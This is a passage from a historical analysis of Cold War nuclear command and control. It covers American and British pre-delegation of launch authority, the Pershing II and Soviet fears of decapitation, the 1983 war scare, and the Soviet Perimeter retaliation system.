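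The Emergency Rocket Communications System addressed a different weakness, the loss of the links that carry an order. SAC began developing this command missile in September 1961 and declared three temporary launch sites in Nebraska operational in July 1963, according to Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System*. In 1967 the system moved to Minuteman missiles in Missouri, each carrying two radio transmitters in place of the warhead. Hill lists ten missiles, while the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* lists six, rising to as many as twelve by the mid-1980s.

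People had to start the system. According to Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2025), a missile crew that received a valid launch order would copy it into the payload and fire the rocket east or west, so that it passed within sight of SAC's bases. Near the top of the rocket's flight, the payload would separate and broadcast the order for up to 30 minutes. Bomber and missile crews who heard the order would then carry out the attack.

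The rocket was useful only if someone with the authority to give an order survived. With delegated authority, a surviving SAC commander could give the order himself and use the rocket to send it to crews he had no other way of reaching. The Air Force retired the system in 1991, after secure communications satellites had made it unnecessary.

### The scare of the late 1970s

By the late 1970s the danger to American command looked worse. Soviet submarines near the coast could hit Washington within minutes, and Soviet land-based missiles had become more accurate. False alarms at the North American air defence command in 1979 and 1980 also made the warning system look unreliable.

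One response was to launch sooner. Launch on warning and launch under attack entered the official war plans under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, according to the National Security Archive. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, estimated in a 1975 report that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. If Soviet missiles could arrive in 15 minutes, that left about eight minutes for everything up to the decision, and a missile fired at Washington from just offshore might have left none.

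The larger effort went into protecting the president, his successors and their communications. Carter's Presidential Directive 53, of November 1979, called for telecommunications that would let national leaders direct retaliation during and after a nuclear attack. Presidential Directive 58, of June 1980, dealt with the survival of the government, including plans to move officials out of Washington to protected workplaces. Weeks later Carter signed Directive 59 on targeting, which looked far more threatening to Moscow.

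Reagan then included command and communications in his strategic programme of October 1981, and told the public that they were just as important as the programme's new bombers and missiles. The work included better airborne command posts, command centres that could move by road, a ground radio network that could survive an electromagnetic pulse, and the Milstar satellites, which were designed to resist jamming and nuclear effects.

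Wider delegation would not have suited these presidents' aims. They hoped to choose limited strikes, hold forces back and perhaps end a nuclear war before it destroyed everything, which required someone to remain in charge for days or weeks. An officer with standing orders can retaliate, but he may be unable to negotiate or to stop the other commanders.

A less flattering explanation for the focus on protecting command is that the United States already had most of what pre-delegation could offer, if Blair is right that it was still in force. Protection would then have been the obvious thing left to buy. Outsiders would also have seen only the protection, because advance authority was kept secret. According to Burr, it was so secret that even the people who wrote top secret studies of command vulnerability were constrained from discussing it. They would naturally have recommended another option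 if they couldn't mention pre-delegation.

### Britain's deputies and letters

Britain was a smaller target than the United States and much closer to Soviet missiles. In *Learning to love the bomb*, Twigge and Scott (1999) found from archival records that the British government responded to these missiles by designating a deputy prime minister with authority to launch. This devolution kept the decision in civilian hands.

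A British directive of September 1962 authorised the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, to order retaliation on his own authority if nuclear weapons had already struck Britain and he could reach neither the prime minister nor a deputy. Gower's *United Kingdom* gives the same order of authority for the years when bombers carried the British deterrent: the prime minister, then the nominated ministers, and only "in extremis" the air force commander. Gower was closely involved in British nuclear command between 2008 and 2014, but used only public information. Unlike the American instructions, the 1962 directive did not authorise the first use of nuclear weapons against a conventional invasion.

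Submarines took over Britain's nuclear deterrent in 1968, and from 1969 at least one was always on patrol. According to The Independent, each has carried a handwritten letter from the prime minister since the early 1970s, for its captain to open if a nuclear strike has destroyed Britain and nobody is left to authorise a launch. The letters are identical and kept in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*.

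The prime minister's usual options, according to the historian Peter Hennessy, are to tell the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to place himself under an allied navy, or to use his own judgment. Only the last is pre-delegation in the full sense. With the others, the prime minister has already made the decision, perhaps years earlier and without knowing who would attack or why, and the captain only has to establish that Britain has been destroyed. He has time to do this carefully because an enemy would struggle to find his submarine.

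Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said that control over the use of British nuclear weapons remains solely with the prime minister, in answers reported in UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*. That could be true even after Britain had been destroyed, depending on what the prime minister's letter to submarine captains says. Historians may never find out what past prime ministers chose, because the Ministry of Defence keeps each letter only until a new one replaces it, according to a freedom-of-information reply quoted in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*.

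### Do the dates and reasons fit?

The delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons in American air defence does not support the argument that fear of decapitation led to pre-delegation. Eisenhower would have wanted it even if the president had been perfectly safe. In November 1968 the Pentagon was still reminding commanders of their 1956 authority, although missiles had by then overtaken bombers as the main threat.

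SAC's authority to retaliate is better evidence that fear of decapitation led to pre-delegation. In secret discussions among themselves, officials gave loss of contact as their reason for granting it, and it applied only if contact was lost. The timing fits this explanation less well. When Eisenhower signed the authorisation in May 1957, the Soviet Union had not yet successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and its bombers would have needed hours to reach Washington.

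Soviet missiles were still poorly suited to destroying a hardened command post in 1960. In a July paper that year, the Executive Office of the President estimated that the Soviet Union would need 33 of its best existing missiles to be 90 percent sure of putting more than 100 pounds per square inch of blast pressure on a target. It expected the number to fall to 8 by mid-1963 and perhaps to 4 later in the decade. Eisenhower had therefore delegated before the Soviet Union posed the fast, precise threat that worried writers in the 1980s. He still had reason for fear, because a single bomber that got through could have destroyed the White House.

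Fear of decapitation has more difficulty accounting for what happened as the threat grew. The simple model in the previous section implies that delegation becomes more valuable as command becomes easier to destroy. Yet in 1968, when the Soviet missile force was far larger, Johnson's advisers restricted what commanders could do. They probably did so because the Soviet Union would now use those missiles to destroy American cities if commanders launched a needless all-out attack. A growing threat can thus lead leaders to keep pre-delegation but tighten its terms.

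Britain fits the argument more closely. It appointed the deputies after the Soviet missiles appeared, and Cross had authority only when none of the deputies could be reached. The letters are weaker evidence because Britain introduced them along with a new weapon, the missile submarine. A broken transmitter can cut a submarine off from London, so its captain would need instructions even if no enemy had ever planned to kill a prime minister.

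## What did Soviet leaders fear from the Pershing II?

The Pershing II was a nuclear missile that the US Army deployed in West Germany from late 1983. Soviet planners believed it could hit command posts around Moscow before anyone there had time to order retaliation. American officials mostly said it couldn't fly that far. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack in these years, but weaker evidence that they feared a decapitation strike in particular.

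### The missile and its range

The Pershing II's predecessor, the Pershing 1a, had a range of about 400 miles and was so inaccurate that it carried a warhead of up to 400 kilotons. Maloney (2015) writes in *Dangerously Straining the System* that the early Pershing II design was meant for dispersed battlefield targets or hardened underground command bunkers. Fins steered the Pershing II's warhead as it fell, making it accurate enough to use a much smaller yield, between 5 and 80 kilotons. NATO planned to deploy 108 Pershing IIs, with one warhead each, and several hundred slower cruise missiles in response to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach targets across Western Europe. The first Pershing IIs arrived on 22 November 1983, the day the West German parliament voted to accept them. The first battery was ready for combat on 15 December, and all 108 missiles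 were in place by the end of 1985.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the government released in 2015, is the most detailed American study of Soviet fears. It gives the Pershing II's range as 1,800 km. The planned bases at Mutlangen, Neu-Ulm and Heilbronn in southern Germany were all a little over 2,000 km from Moscow, so the missile would have fallen about 200 km short.

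However, Maloney cites a 1978 American interagency review that argued a range of 1,150 miles (1,850 km) "could reach Moscow". Both claims can be true because the missile travelled by road. Moscow is only about 1,730 km from Lübeck, on West Germany's Baltic coast. An American unit would have had to drive most of the length of the country and set up almost on the East German border. That would have been a strange place to put such a valuable weapon, but a cautious Soviet planner couldn't rule it out.

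Warsaw Pact sources credited the Pershing II with a range of 2,500 km, an accuracy of 30 metres and a warhead that burrowed into the ground before exploding. The United States had designed a burrowing warhead but cancelled it. The range estimate may have been a worst case, or it may have come from espionage, which Maloney thinks was probably how Moscow learned of the missile's characteristics. A Soviet analyst who saw an American paper about holding Moscow at risk would have had little reason to believe public assurances that the missile couldn't reach the city.

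### How many minutes?

Both sides quoted very short flight times for the Pershing II. In January 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Ronald Reagan that the missile "takes only 7 or 8 minutes", according to meeting minutes that Maloney quotes. CIA director William Casey added that the Soviets had been building the ability to launch on warning within 20 minutes and that the Pershing would give them eight. At a conference in Moscow that month, a Soviet specialist put the flight time at five to six minutes.

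These times are too short for a flight to Moscow. On the most efficient arc, a missile needs about 11 minutes to travel 1,800 km and about 12 to reach Moscow from the bases. Weinberger's figure fits a target just inside the Soviet border. In five or six minutes, the missile would not have flown beyond Poland unless it took a much flatter path, which would have reduced its range. The advisory board reports that the Soviets calculated Moscow would have about eight minutes of *warning*. That is plausible if the flight took 12 minutes and Soviet radars needed the first four to detect the missile.

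The table shows how little of this time a leader could spend deciding. The time for each step is an assumption, and the other columns give the minutes left before impact after that step.

| Step | Assumed minutes | 6-minute flight | 10-minute flight | 30-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | 1 | 5 | 9 | 29 |
| Assess whether it is real | 2 | 3 | 7 | 27 |
| Reach the leader | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
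| Set aside time to transmit the order | 1 | 0 | 4 | 24 |

The bottom row shows the time left for the decision. A 30-minute flight, typical of a missile fired from the United States, leaves the leader 24 minutes, enough to consult his colleagues. A ten-minute flight leaves him four minutes, and a six-minute flight leaves none. If detection takes four minutes, the 12-minute flight to Moscow leaves him three.

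If aides need five minutes to reach the leader instead of two, the four minutes left in the ten-minute case shrink to one. Such delays were a real problem in Moscow. The advisory board thought that at most three Soviet politicians could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that in an extreme rush the general secretary might have to do it alone. Yuri Andropov, the general secretary at the time, was seriously ill from late September 1983 and died the following February. Only the top leaders could release the codes that unlocked the missiles. If they failed to act, the board wrote, the arsenal would "probably sit by, helpless", an outcome Perimeter was meant to prevent.

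The Soviet Union had just spent heavily on earlier warning of missile attack. In the 1970s, its radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of missiles from the United States. New radars and satellites had raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983, but the Pershing II then cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to below the 1970s level.

These times are all for an attack on Moscow, and American planners would have found it hard to hit the Soviet missile silos at the same moment. If the United States had launched its intercontinental missiles together with the Pershings, the Pershings would have struck the leadership nearly 20 minutes before the other missiles reached the silos. In exercises, Soviet crews had launched some missiles within three minutes of an order. If the United States had launched the intercontinental missiles first so that everything landed together, Moscow would have had half an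 hour of warning. A Pershing strike on Moscow would therefore have worked best if nobody outside the capital could order a launch, which appeared to be the case in the Soviet Union.

### Submarines and Directive 59

Missiles from American submarines could already reach Moscow with little warning. The advisory board estimates that Soviet radars in the 1970s gave between 5 and 15 minutes' warning of them, so the Pershing II's eight minutes was not new. But the Pershing II was more accurate, which mattered because Soviet leaders had spent thirty years building hardened command posts under and around Moscow. A warhead that lands several hundred metres away can destroy the Kremlin but may leave a deep bunker intact. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, gives the example of a moderately accurate missile that threatens a silo able to withstand 300 pounds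 per square inch, but probably not one able to withstand 2,000.

Analysts compare such weapons by a measure called counter-military potential:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Here Y is the warhead's yield, and CEP is the radius within which half the warheads land. Trident I, the newest American submarine missile of the time, carried warheads of about 100 kilotons with a CEP of perhaps 400 metres. With a yield of 80 kilotons and the CEP of 30 metres that Warsaw Pact sources assumed, a Pershing II warhead scores about 150 times higher. The practical gap was smaller, because submarines carried far more warheads and could have sent several to each bunker. Still, Soviet leaders who had relied on bunkers had reason to think the Pershing II made them less safe.

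They also had reason to think the United States wanted to destroy those bunkers. Presidential Directive 59, which Jimmy Carter signed in July 1980, called for plans to strike Soviet military forces and the system that commanded them, and American officials made clear that the targets included the political leadership. They presented the directive as a way to deter Soviet leaders by threatening what those leaders valued most. But in a secret document that October, Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, called it a "new nuclear strategy" that would make American forces readier for "a sudden preemptive strike", according to the advisory board.

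The GRU's reading went too far, since nothing in the directive ordered a surprise attack, but it was not absurd. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, found that neither superpower ever settled on the view that both would always remain vulnerable, and that each kept trying to escape its vulnerability by building new weapons or changing its strategy. Soviet leaders could easily have seen a plan to target them and a missile that could reach their bunkers within minutes as parts of one project, although NATO had chosen the missile seven months before Carter signed the directive.

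### Operation RYAN

The KGB's search for signs of an American attack began more than two years before the first Pershing II arrived. In the spring of 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made advance warning of such a strike the agency's top priority. The operation became known as RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack" (the V stands for "surprise"). KGB officers abroad had to look for American war plans and for preparations around the president's airborne command post, and to track sales of jewellery and rare paintings.

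The KGB had also used a computer model of the same name since 1979. According to the advisory board, a staff of about 200 maintained its database of 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors. The model fixed American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its designers considered the country safe at 60 but would have preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

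The Politburo received monthly reports from the model, but the board found no sign that the armed forces tied any war plan to the model's results. East German intelligence doubted the technology. Markus Wolf, its foreign intelligence chief, remarked when he heard of the project that Soviet experience showed a danger that computer schemes would never be implemented (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*).

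In February 1983 the KGB sent its London office a directive warning that the Pershing II's short flight time would make an attack especially hard to detect in time. Officers had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had found anything. None of the London officers working on this believed an attack was close, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also suspected that their own office had made things worse by sending alarming reports to satisfy headquarters.

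The KGB devoted a lot of staff to RYAN in secret, where it had no propaganda value, so the program is good evidence of worry in Moscow. It is poor evidence of a fear of decapitation, though, because its model measured national strength as a whole, and a state can fall far behind economically while its leaders remain able to give orders.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. The 1983 exercise used new message formats and simulated a rise from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Jones and colleagues point out that the broader manoeuvres that autumn included 170 flights carrying 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

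Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. They stopped ordinary flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, decided not to raise the American alert level in response. He later wrote that one Soviet air army's orders had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The State Department published his account in its official history in 2021 but later removed it. The National Security Archive reposted it in November 2025.

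Jones and colleagues consider the 1990 study the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real. The advisory board had "little doubt" that the exercise worried the Soviets but found it hard to say how much. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian who also took the Soviet alarm seriously, distinguished 1983 from the Cuban missile crisis, when American nuclear forces had been on full alert.

Other historians find little sign of a crisis. Simon Miles examined Warsaw Pact archives for his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't* and concluded that Soviet and allied officials did not expect an imminent attack. Mark Kramer, who calls the episode a non-crisis, argues that the Politburo's records show no alarm about the exercise. American intelligence analysts had already reasoned in a May 1984 estimate that a government expecting an attack would have put more than selected air units on alert. Maloney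 adds that Western intelligence detected no significant preparations for a ground war.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because air units can prepare for war without their political leaders expecting one. Soviet war plans assumed that NATO would use a large training exercise as cover for an attack, so commanders near the border had reason to get ready during any exercise that looked unusually realistic. The Politburo's records don't mention a fear of imminent war, but this is only suggestive, because few members discussed security and Andropov was ill. The board relied partly on intercepted communications that are still secret, so outsiders can't check how it reached its conclusion. The evidence that part of the air force went on alert is stronger than the evidence that Kremlin leaders believed war was days away.

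However the alert is interpreted, it provides little evidence about Soviet fears of decapitation by the Pershing II, because it ended on 11 November, eleven days before the first missile reached West Germany.

### Surprise attack or decapitation?

Most measures the Soviet armed forces took in the early 1980s protected their weapons rather than their leaders. Before 1980, submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. The navy began shortening that time three years before the Pershing II arrived, and by 1985 it was down to 20 minutes. In January 1983 the armed forces also added an alert condition for a surprise attack already under way, with orders to disperse and prepare to launch. These measures would have made sense even if the leaders had been completely safe.

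American analysts later ran simulations approximating the KGB's model, which suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its military objectives. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still have been more than enough to devastate the United States if someone had given the order to launch them.

Several pieces of evidence suggest more directly that the Soviets feared losing command of their forces. The advisory board says they feared that a Pershing II with a 2,500 km range could strike command targets around Moscow with little or no warning. In August 1981 Leonid Brezhnev had his allies sign a secret agreement that let Moscow order their forces to war without consulting them, because there might not be time to. When Brezhnev died in November 1982, officers worried about who could release nuclear weapons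 if the United States attacked. In three published articles, Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, seemed to question whether ageing leaders could make decisions in a crisis. The board thought he may have been indirectly arguing for pre-delegation to the General Staff.

Ogarkov's doubts and the anxiety after Brezhnev's death had a domestic cause in the poor health of Soviet leaders. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985, and a sick leader may fail to give an order in time whatever the enemy does. The Pershing II made this existing weakness more dangerous. The board also found no evidence that launch authority had passed to the General Staff or to the commanders of the nuclear forces.

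Soviet statements about the missile should be read with caution, because Moscow was trying to stop the deployment. It funded peace groups in Western Europe and publicly threatened to adopt launch on warning if the missiles arrived. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, wrote in *Pravda* that the new missiles might give Washington an "irresistible temptation" to use them. Ogarkov called them "a means for a first strike" but insisted in the same article that the defender would always have enough weapons left to retaliate. That claim was meant to deter Washington, and it did not address whether anyone would survive to order the retaliation.

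The Soviets' secret preparations are more convincing evidence of what they feared. According to Maloney, the GRU created a special unit to hunt down Pershing II missiles and their crews well before any were deployed. The CIA estimated in 1983 that, if a war in Europe turned nuclear, the Soviets would fire 20 to 25 missiles at places where the Pershings might be. If these were SS-20s, 60 to 75 warheads of 150 kilotons each would have exploded over southern Germany.

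A later CIA study, published by the National Security Archive, concluded that the Pershing II gave Soviet commanders "an additional incentive" to strike first once NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons. The study acknowledged uncertainty about how far the war scare reflected a real fear of imminent attack. If it was right about the incentive, the missile pushed Soviet planners towards an early launch, which did not require delegating launch authority.

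### How the missile went away

In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the Pershing II if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and older missiles of similar range, but Moscow refused. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union gave up far more, having deployed 441 SS-20s with 1,323 warheads, while the United States had deployed 108 Pershing IIs with one warhead each and a few hundred cruise missiles. Gorbachev also had economic and political reasons to accept these terms, so the treaty alone can't show how much Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II. But it is consistent with Weinberger's 1983 prediction that they would do "almost anything to get rid of it".

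The United States destroyed its last Pershing II in May 1991. By then Trident II, a submarine-launched missile accurate enough to threaten hardened targets, had been in service for more than a year. The INF Treaty did not cover sea-based missiles, and no one disputed that Trident II had the range to reach Moscow.

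## What does the Soviet Perimeter system do, and was that fear the reason for it?

Perimeter is a backup for the people who would normally order Soviet, and now Russian, missiles to launch. If an attack kills them, a crew in a protected bunker can launch rockets that broadcast the order in flight, and the surviving missiles fire. The Ministry of Defence ordered work on the system in 1974, five years before NATO decided to deploy the Pershing II, so that decision cannot have prompted the project. The armed forces put Perimeter on combat duty in January 1985, about fourteen months after the first Pershing II reached West Germany.

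### From the switch to the launch

Moscow has never published a full description of Perimeter, so outsiders rely on a few people who built it or interviewed its builders. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details for Blair. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had helped develop Perimeter. The American journalist David Hoffman gave much the same account in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

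In Blair's account, the General Staff, the highest body in the Soviet military, turns Perimeter on during a crisis by sending a "fail deadly" message from its underground war room to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains the part of the missile unlock codes that the General Staff normally withholds so that nobody below it can launch. With that part, the bunker can produce a valid launch order on its own. In Hoffman's account, the country's leader turns the system on himself, by flipping a switch that passes the decision to launch to someone else.

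Equipment then checks for nuclear explosions and for a break in contact with the General Staff. The possible signs of an explosion include light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure, though the Soviet witnesses don't agree on the list. According to Thompson's article, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system shuts down if the line to the General Staff stays open and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without more signs of attack, because somebody is presumably still alive to give orders. If the line goes dead, launch authority passes directly to whoever is on duty in the bunker. Hoffman says three officers are on duty there, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, mentions a single man.

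The order travels through a buried low-frequency antenna to command missiles up to 600 miles away. The designers based the main type of command missile on the SS-17 intercontinental missile. According to Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, an automatic gyrocompass calculated the direction of flight in advance and could store it even through a nuclear strike on the launcher. The command missiles fly for about 30 minutes and transmit orders to the missile fields below. Blair says the nuclear missiles, including those on trucks, then fire without any action by their crews.

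| Step | Blair's account | Thompson's and Hoffman's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the system on in a crisis | Human (General Staff) | Human (the leader or another senior official) |
| Detect nuclear explosions | Machine | Machine |
| Check the link to the General Staff | Machine | Machine |
| Decide to launch the command missiles | Machine, with a small team to carry out "mechanical procedures" | Human (the duty crew) |
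| Broadcast the order | Machine | Machine |
| Launch the surviving missiles | Machine | Machine |

Perimeter checks for contact with the General Staff, which is odd if its purpose was to cope with the death of the politicians. A possible explanation is Blair's claim that the Soviet military, like the American, held all the codes it needed to order an all-out attack. The generals could then have retaliated without the Kremlin, and would have needed Perimeter only for an attack that killed them too. However, the American advisory board that studied the war scare in 1990 believed that only the top politicians could release the codes. If the board was right, then without Perimeter, killing the politicians could have been enough to prevent retaliation.

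The Soviet military tested the system on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated the radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command missile at Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. Blair identifies the command missile as a converted SS-20. In flight, it relayed the order to an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which launched toward a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, about 40 minutes apart, but Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, notes that they seemed unexceptional and were soon forgotten.

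The test is good evidence that the radio relay worked, but much weaker evidence about the sensors, because nobody could set off nuclear weapons around Moscow to check their response.

### Was there ever a version without people?

In the early 1990s John Hines, a researcher at the Pentagon contractor BDM, asked several former Soviet officials about the "Dead Hand". Their answers, published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), contradict each other.

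General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines in December 1992 that a system was in place to launch every surviving missile even if an attack had destroyed all the leaders and command centres. Sensors would trigger the command missiles, and "there was no need for anyone to push a button", according to the notes in the National Security Archive's *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*. Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off. Korobushin replied that the system was not on and was to be activated only in a crisis.

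General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised successive chiefs of the General Staff on strategy, gave a different answer four days later. He first described a command missile that launched once seismic activity showed a massive strike had landed. When Hines pointed out that somebody had to push a button to launch the American command missile, Danilevich agreed, apparently meaning that the Soviet one worked the same way. He then said that the General Staff had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it as "very dangerous", because it could start a nuclear war by accident. The transcript, also from the National Security Archive, has an unclear passage at this point.

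The engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, and that the director of his institute and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry had both approved it. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the same officer who told Hines that the automatic system existed. Surikov said that the trigger "was never realized".

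Korobushin and Surikov may have been talking about different parts of the system. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) distinguishes two ways of launching the command missiles, by hand or by sensors. Either way, the missile crews in the field would have nothing to do, so a general who had spent his career on the links to those crews might well call the whole system automatic. Korobushin's wording may also be inexact, because Hines's colleague wrote up his interview from notes, whereas Danilevich's comes from a tape.

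This explanation doesn't resolve every conflict. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the party's Central Committee on defence industry, also described a working sensor trigger that officials would switch on in a crisis. But he said it was operational by the early 1980s, before the system officially entered service. Burr and Savranskaya leave the question open and note that the weapons historian Steven Zaloga believed the automatic trigger did go into service. Blair himself was later quoted as calling the retaliation "semi-automatic".

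The rejection seems more likely. Surikov had little reason to invent the failure of his own design, and Danilevich separately gave a sensible reason for rejecting it. Hoffman said in an interview carried by Daily Kos (2009) that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation but then backed off, leaving men in the bunker as a "human firewall". The Russian nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig also concludes that the system needs a human action before it can launch.

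It is harder to say how much of a safeguard those men provide. Thompson describes a soldier in an underground bunker with a checklist in front of him, surrounded by evidence that the enemy has just destroyed his country. Military training is meant to make him follow the checklist. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." The crew also cannot independently check what has happened outside, so it may just be approving a result based on the sensor readings.

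### Which threat came first?

| Date | Perimeter | American and NATO plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Ministry of Defence orders development | Missiles with several separately aimed warheads are already in service |
| December 1975 | Designers present a preliminary design of the command missile | |
| December 1979 | First successful launch, with a stand-in for the transmitter | NATO decides to deploy the Pershing II |
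| July 1980 | Flight tests continue | Carter signs Directive 59 |
| November 1983 | Flight tests continue | First Pershing IIs arrive |
| November 1984 | Full test | Deployment continues |
| January 1985 | System enters combat duty | Deployment continues |
| 1986 | Flight tests end | All 108 Pershing IIs are in place |

NATO decided to deploy the Pershing II only two weeks before the first successful flight of Perimeter's command missile, too late to have prompted the Soviet project. Soviet spies might have learned of the Pershing II earlier, but the American review that discussed giving it enough range to reach Moscow dates only from 1978. Directive 59 came six years after the order to develop Perimeter.

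The decision to build a backup makes more sense as part of a change in Soviet strategy that began in the late 1960s. Until then, many Soviet commanders had hoped to strike first if they saw the United States preparing to attack. Their own missiles took hours to prepare, so they had little chance of firing them after a surprise attack. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, opposed both pre-emption and launch on warning so strongly that he forbade discussion of them. According to Burr and Savranskaya, political leaders later pressed the military and the defence industry to make retaliation possible, with harder silos and better warning and command systems, including command missiles.

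This argument took place at a meeting in Crimea in July 1969, according to the recollections of Igor Illarionov, an aide to one of the participants, in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995). Two design bureaus were competing to build the next intercontinental missile. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, told the meeting that some people still hoped to destroy the enemy with a single blow, but that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter the United States. He favoured the design that was better protected against attack. Leonid Brezhnev avoided the quarrel by building both. Keldysh's choice was probably an early version of the SS-17, which designers later turned into the command missile.

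Hines found that Soviet planners worried that weaknesses in their command system might prevent a timely retaliatory strike, and American missiles added to that worry. Danilevich remembered the arrival of multiple warheads in the early 1970s as "extremely unsettling", because one American missile could now attack several targets. The submarine threat to Moscow also predated the Pershing II.

Brezhnev was another weakness. During a 1972 exercise, officers told him that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. He trembled when they asked him to push a button, and wanted his defence minister to assure him that this was definitely an exercise. His health was already failing, and he had a massive stroke in January 1976. Officers who had watched him in 1972 had good reason to want a system that depended less on the leader, but no known document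 shows that such concerns influenced the 1974 order.

Imitation may have mattered as well. Danilevich said that the Americans had a command missile earlier and "we built the same type of system". Korobushin compared the Soviet system to American flying command posts, and dated a "similar but better" Soviet one to 1977. Neither man mentioned the Pershing II in explaining it. Their accounts don't rule out fear of decapitation, since the Americans had built their own systems so that orders could still get through after an attack. But the Soviets could also have copied the Americans out of habit, without a new threat.

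*Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a piece on Hoffman's website, says more simply that Soviet leaders from Brezhnev's time onwards feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, and so they invented the system. The timing is consistent with this, because Brezhnev was in power throughout the 1970s. The evidence from Soviet officials suggests a somewhat broader fear of an American first strike that would destroy weapons and command together.

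The Pershing II could still have sped up the work or changed the design. The command missile had been flying for almost four years when the Pershing II arrived, and there is no public record of an earlier target date to compare with January 1985, when the system went on duty. Flight tests had not ended by then, but this is only weak evidence of haste, because armed forces often keep testing weapons already in service. Danilevich recalled great tension in 1983 but no "war scare" in the General Staff. Kataev, by contrast, called the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and said that the Pershing II could have been aimed only at the leaders in Moscow. The measure he described was a night shift at the Central Committee, so that someone would always be on duty there.

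The design seems to have moved away from automation after the Pershing II arrived. Hines inferred that Akhromeyev rejected the sensor trigger after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. If so, the Soviet military turned down the most automatic option while more Pershing IIs were entering service in West Germany. A system that stays off in peacetime is also a poor defence against a strike without warning. With three minutes to decide, the leader might manage to switch Perimeter on, since that requires less certainty than ordering a launch, but if he didn't, the system would not help him. Perimeter is much better suited to a crisis that has already lasted for hours or days.

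### The case for a backup that lets leaders wait

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to prevent a mistaken launch. A leader warned of incoming missiles may believe he must fire immediately or lose the chance. If he trusts Perimeter to retaliate even after his death, he can switch it on and wait to see whether the warning is real. If it is false, nothing explodes and no missiles are launched.

False warnings were a problem for the Soviet Union. Danilevich remembered flocks of geese causing them, and said false warnings made it too risky to fire at the first sign of attack. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, still counted a false alarm or a misread warning among the serious risks of the Russian and American arsenals.

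The earlier model can show how much a trusted backup might help. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real. As before, *d* is the chance that a real attack cuts off command, and *g* is the chance that the backup then works. Suppose the leader thinks that failing to answer a real attack would be just as bad as starting a war over a false one. Launching now goes wrong if the warning is false, with a probability of 1 − p. Waiting goes wrong if the attack is real, command fails and the backup fails too. He should therefore launch only if

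p × d × (1 − g) > 1 − p

With *d* at 0.6 and no backup, he launches once he is 62.5 percent sure that the attack is real. With a backup that has a 0.7 chance of working, he waits until he is about 85 percent sure. If he dreads starting a needless war more than failing to retaliate, both thresholds rise, but the backup still gives him more reason to wait.

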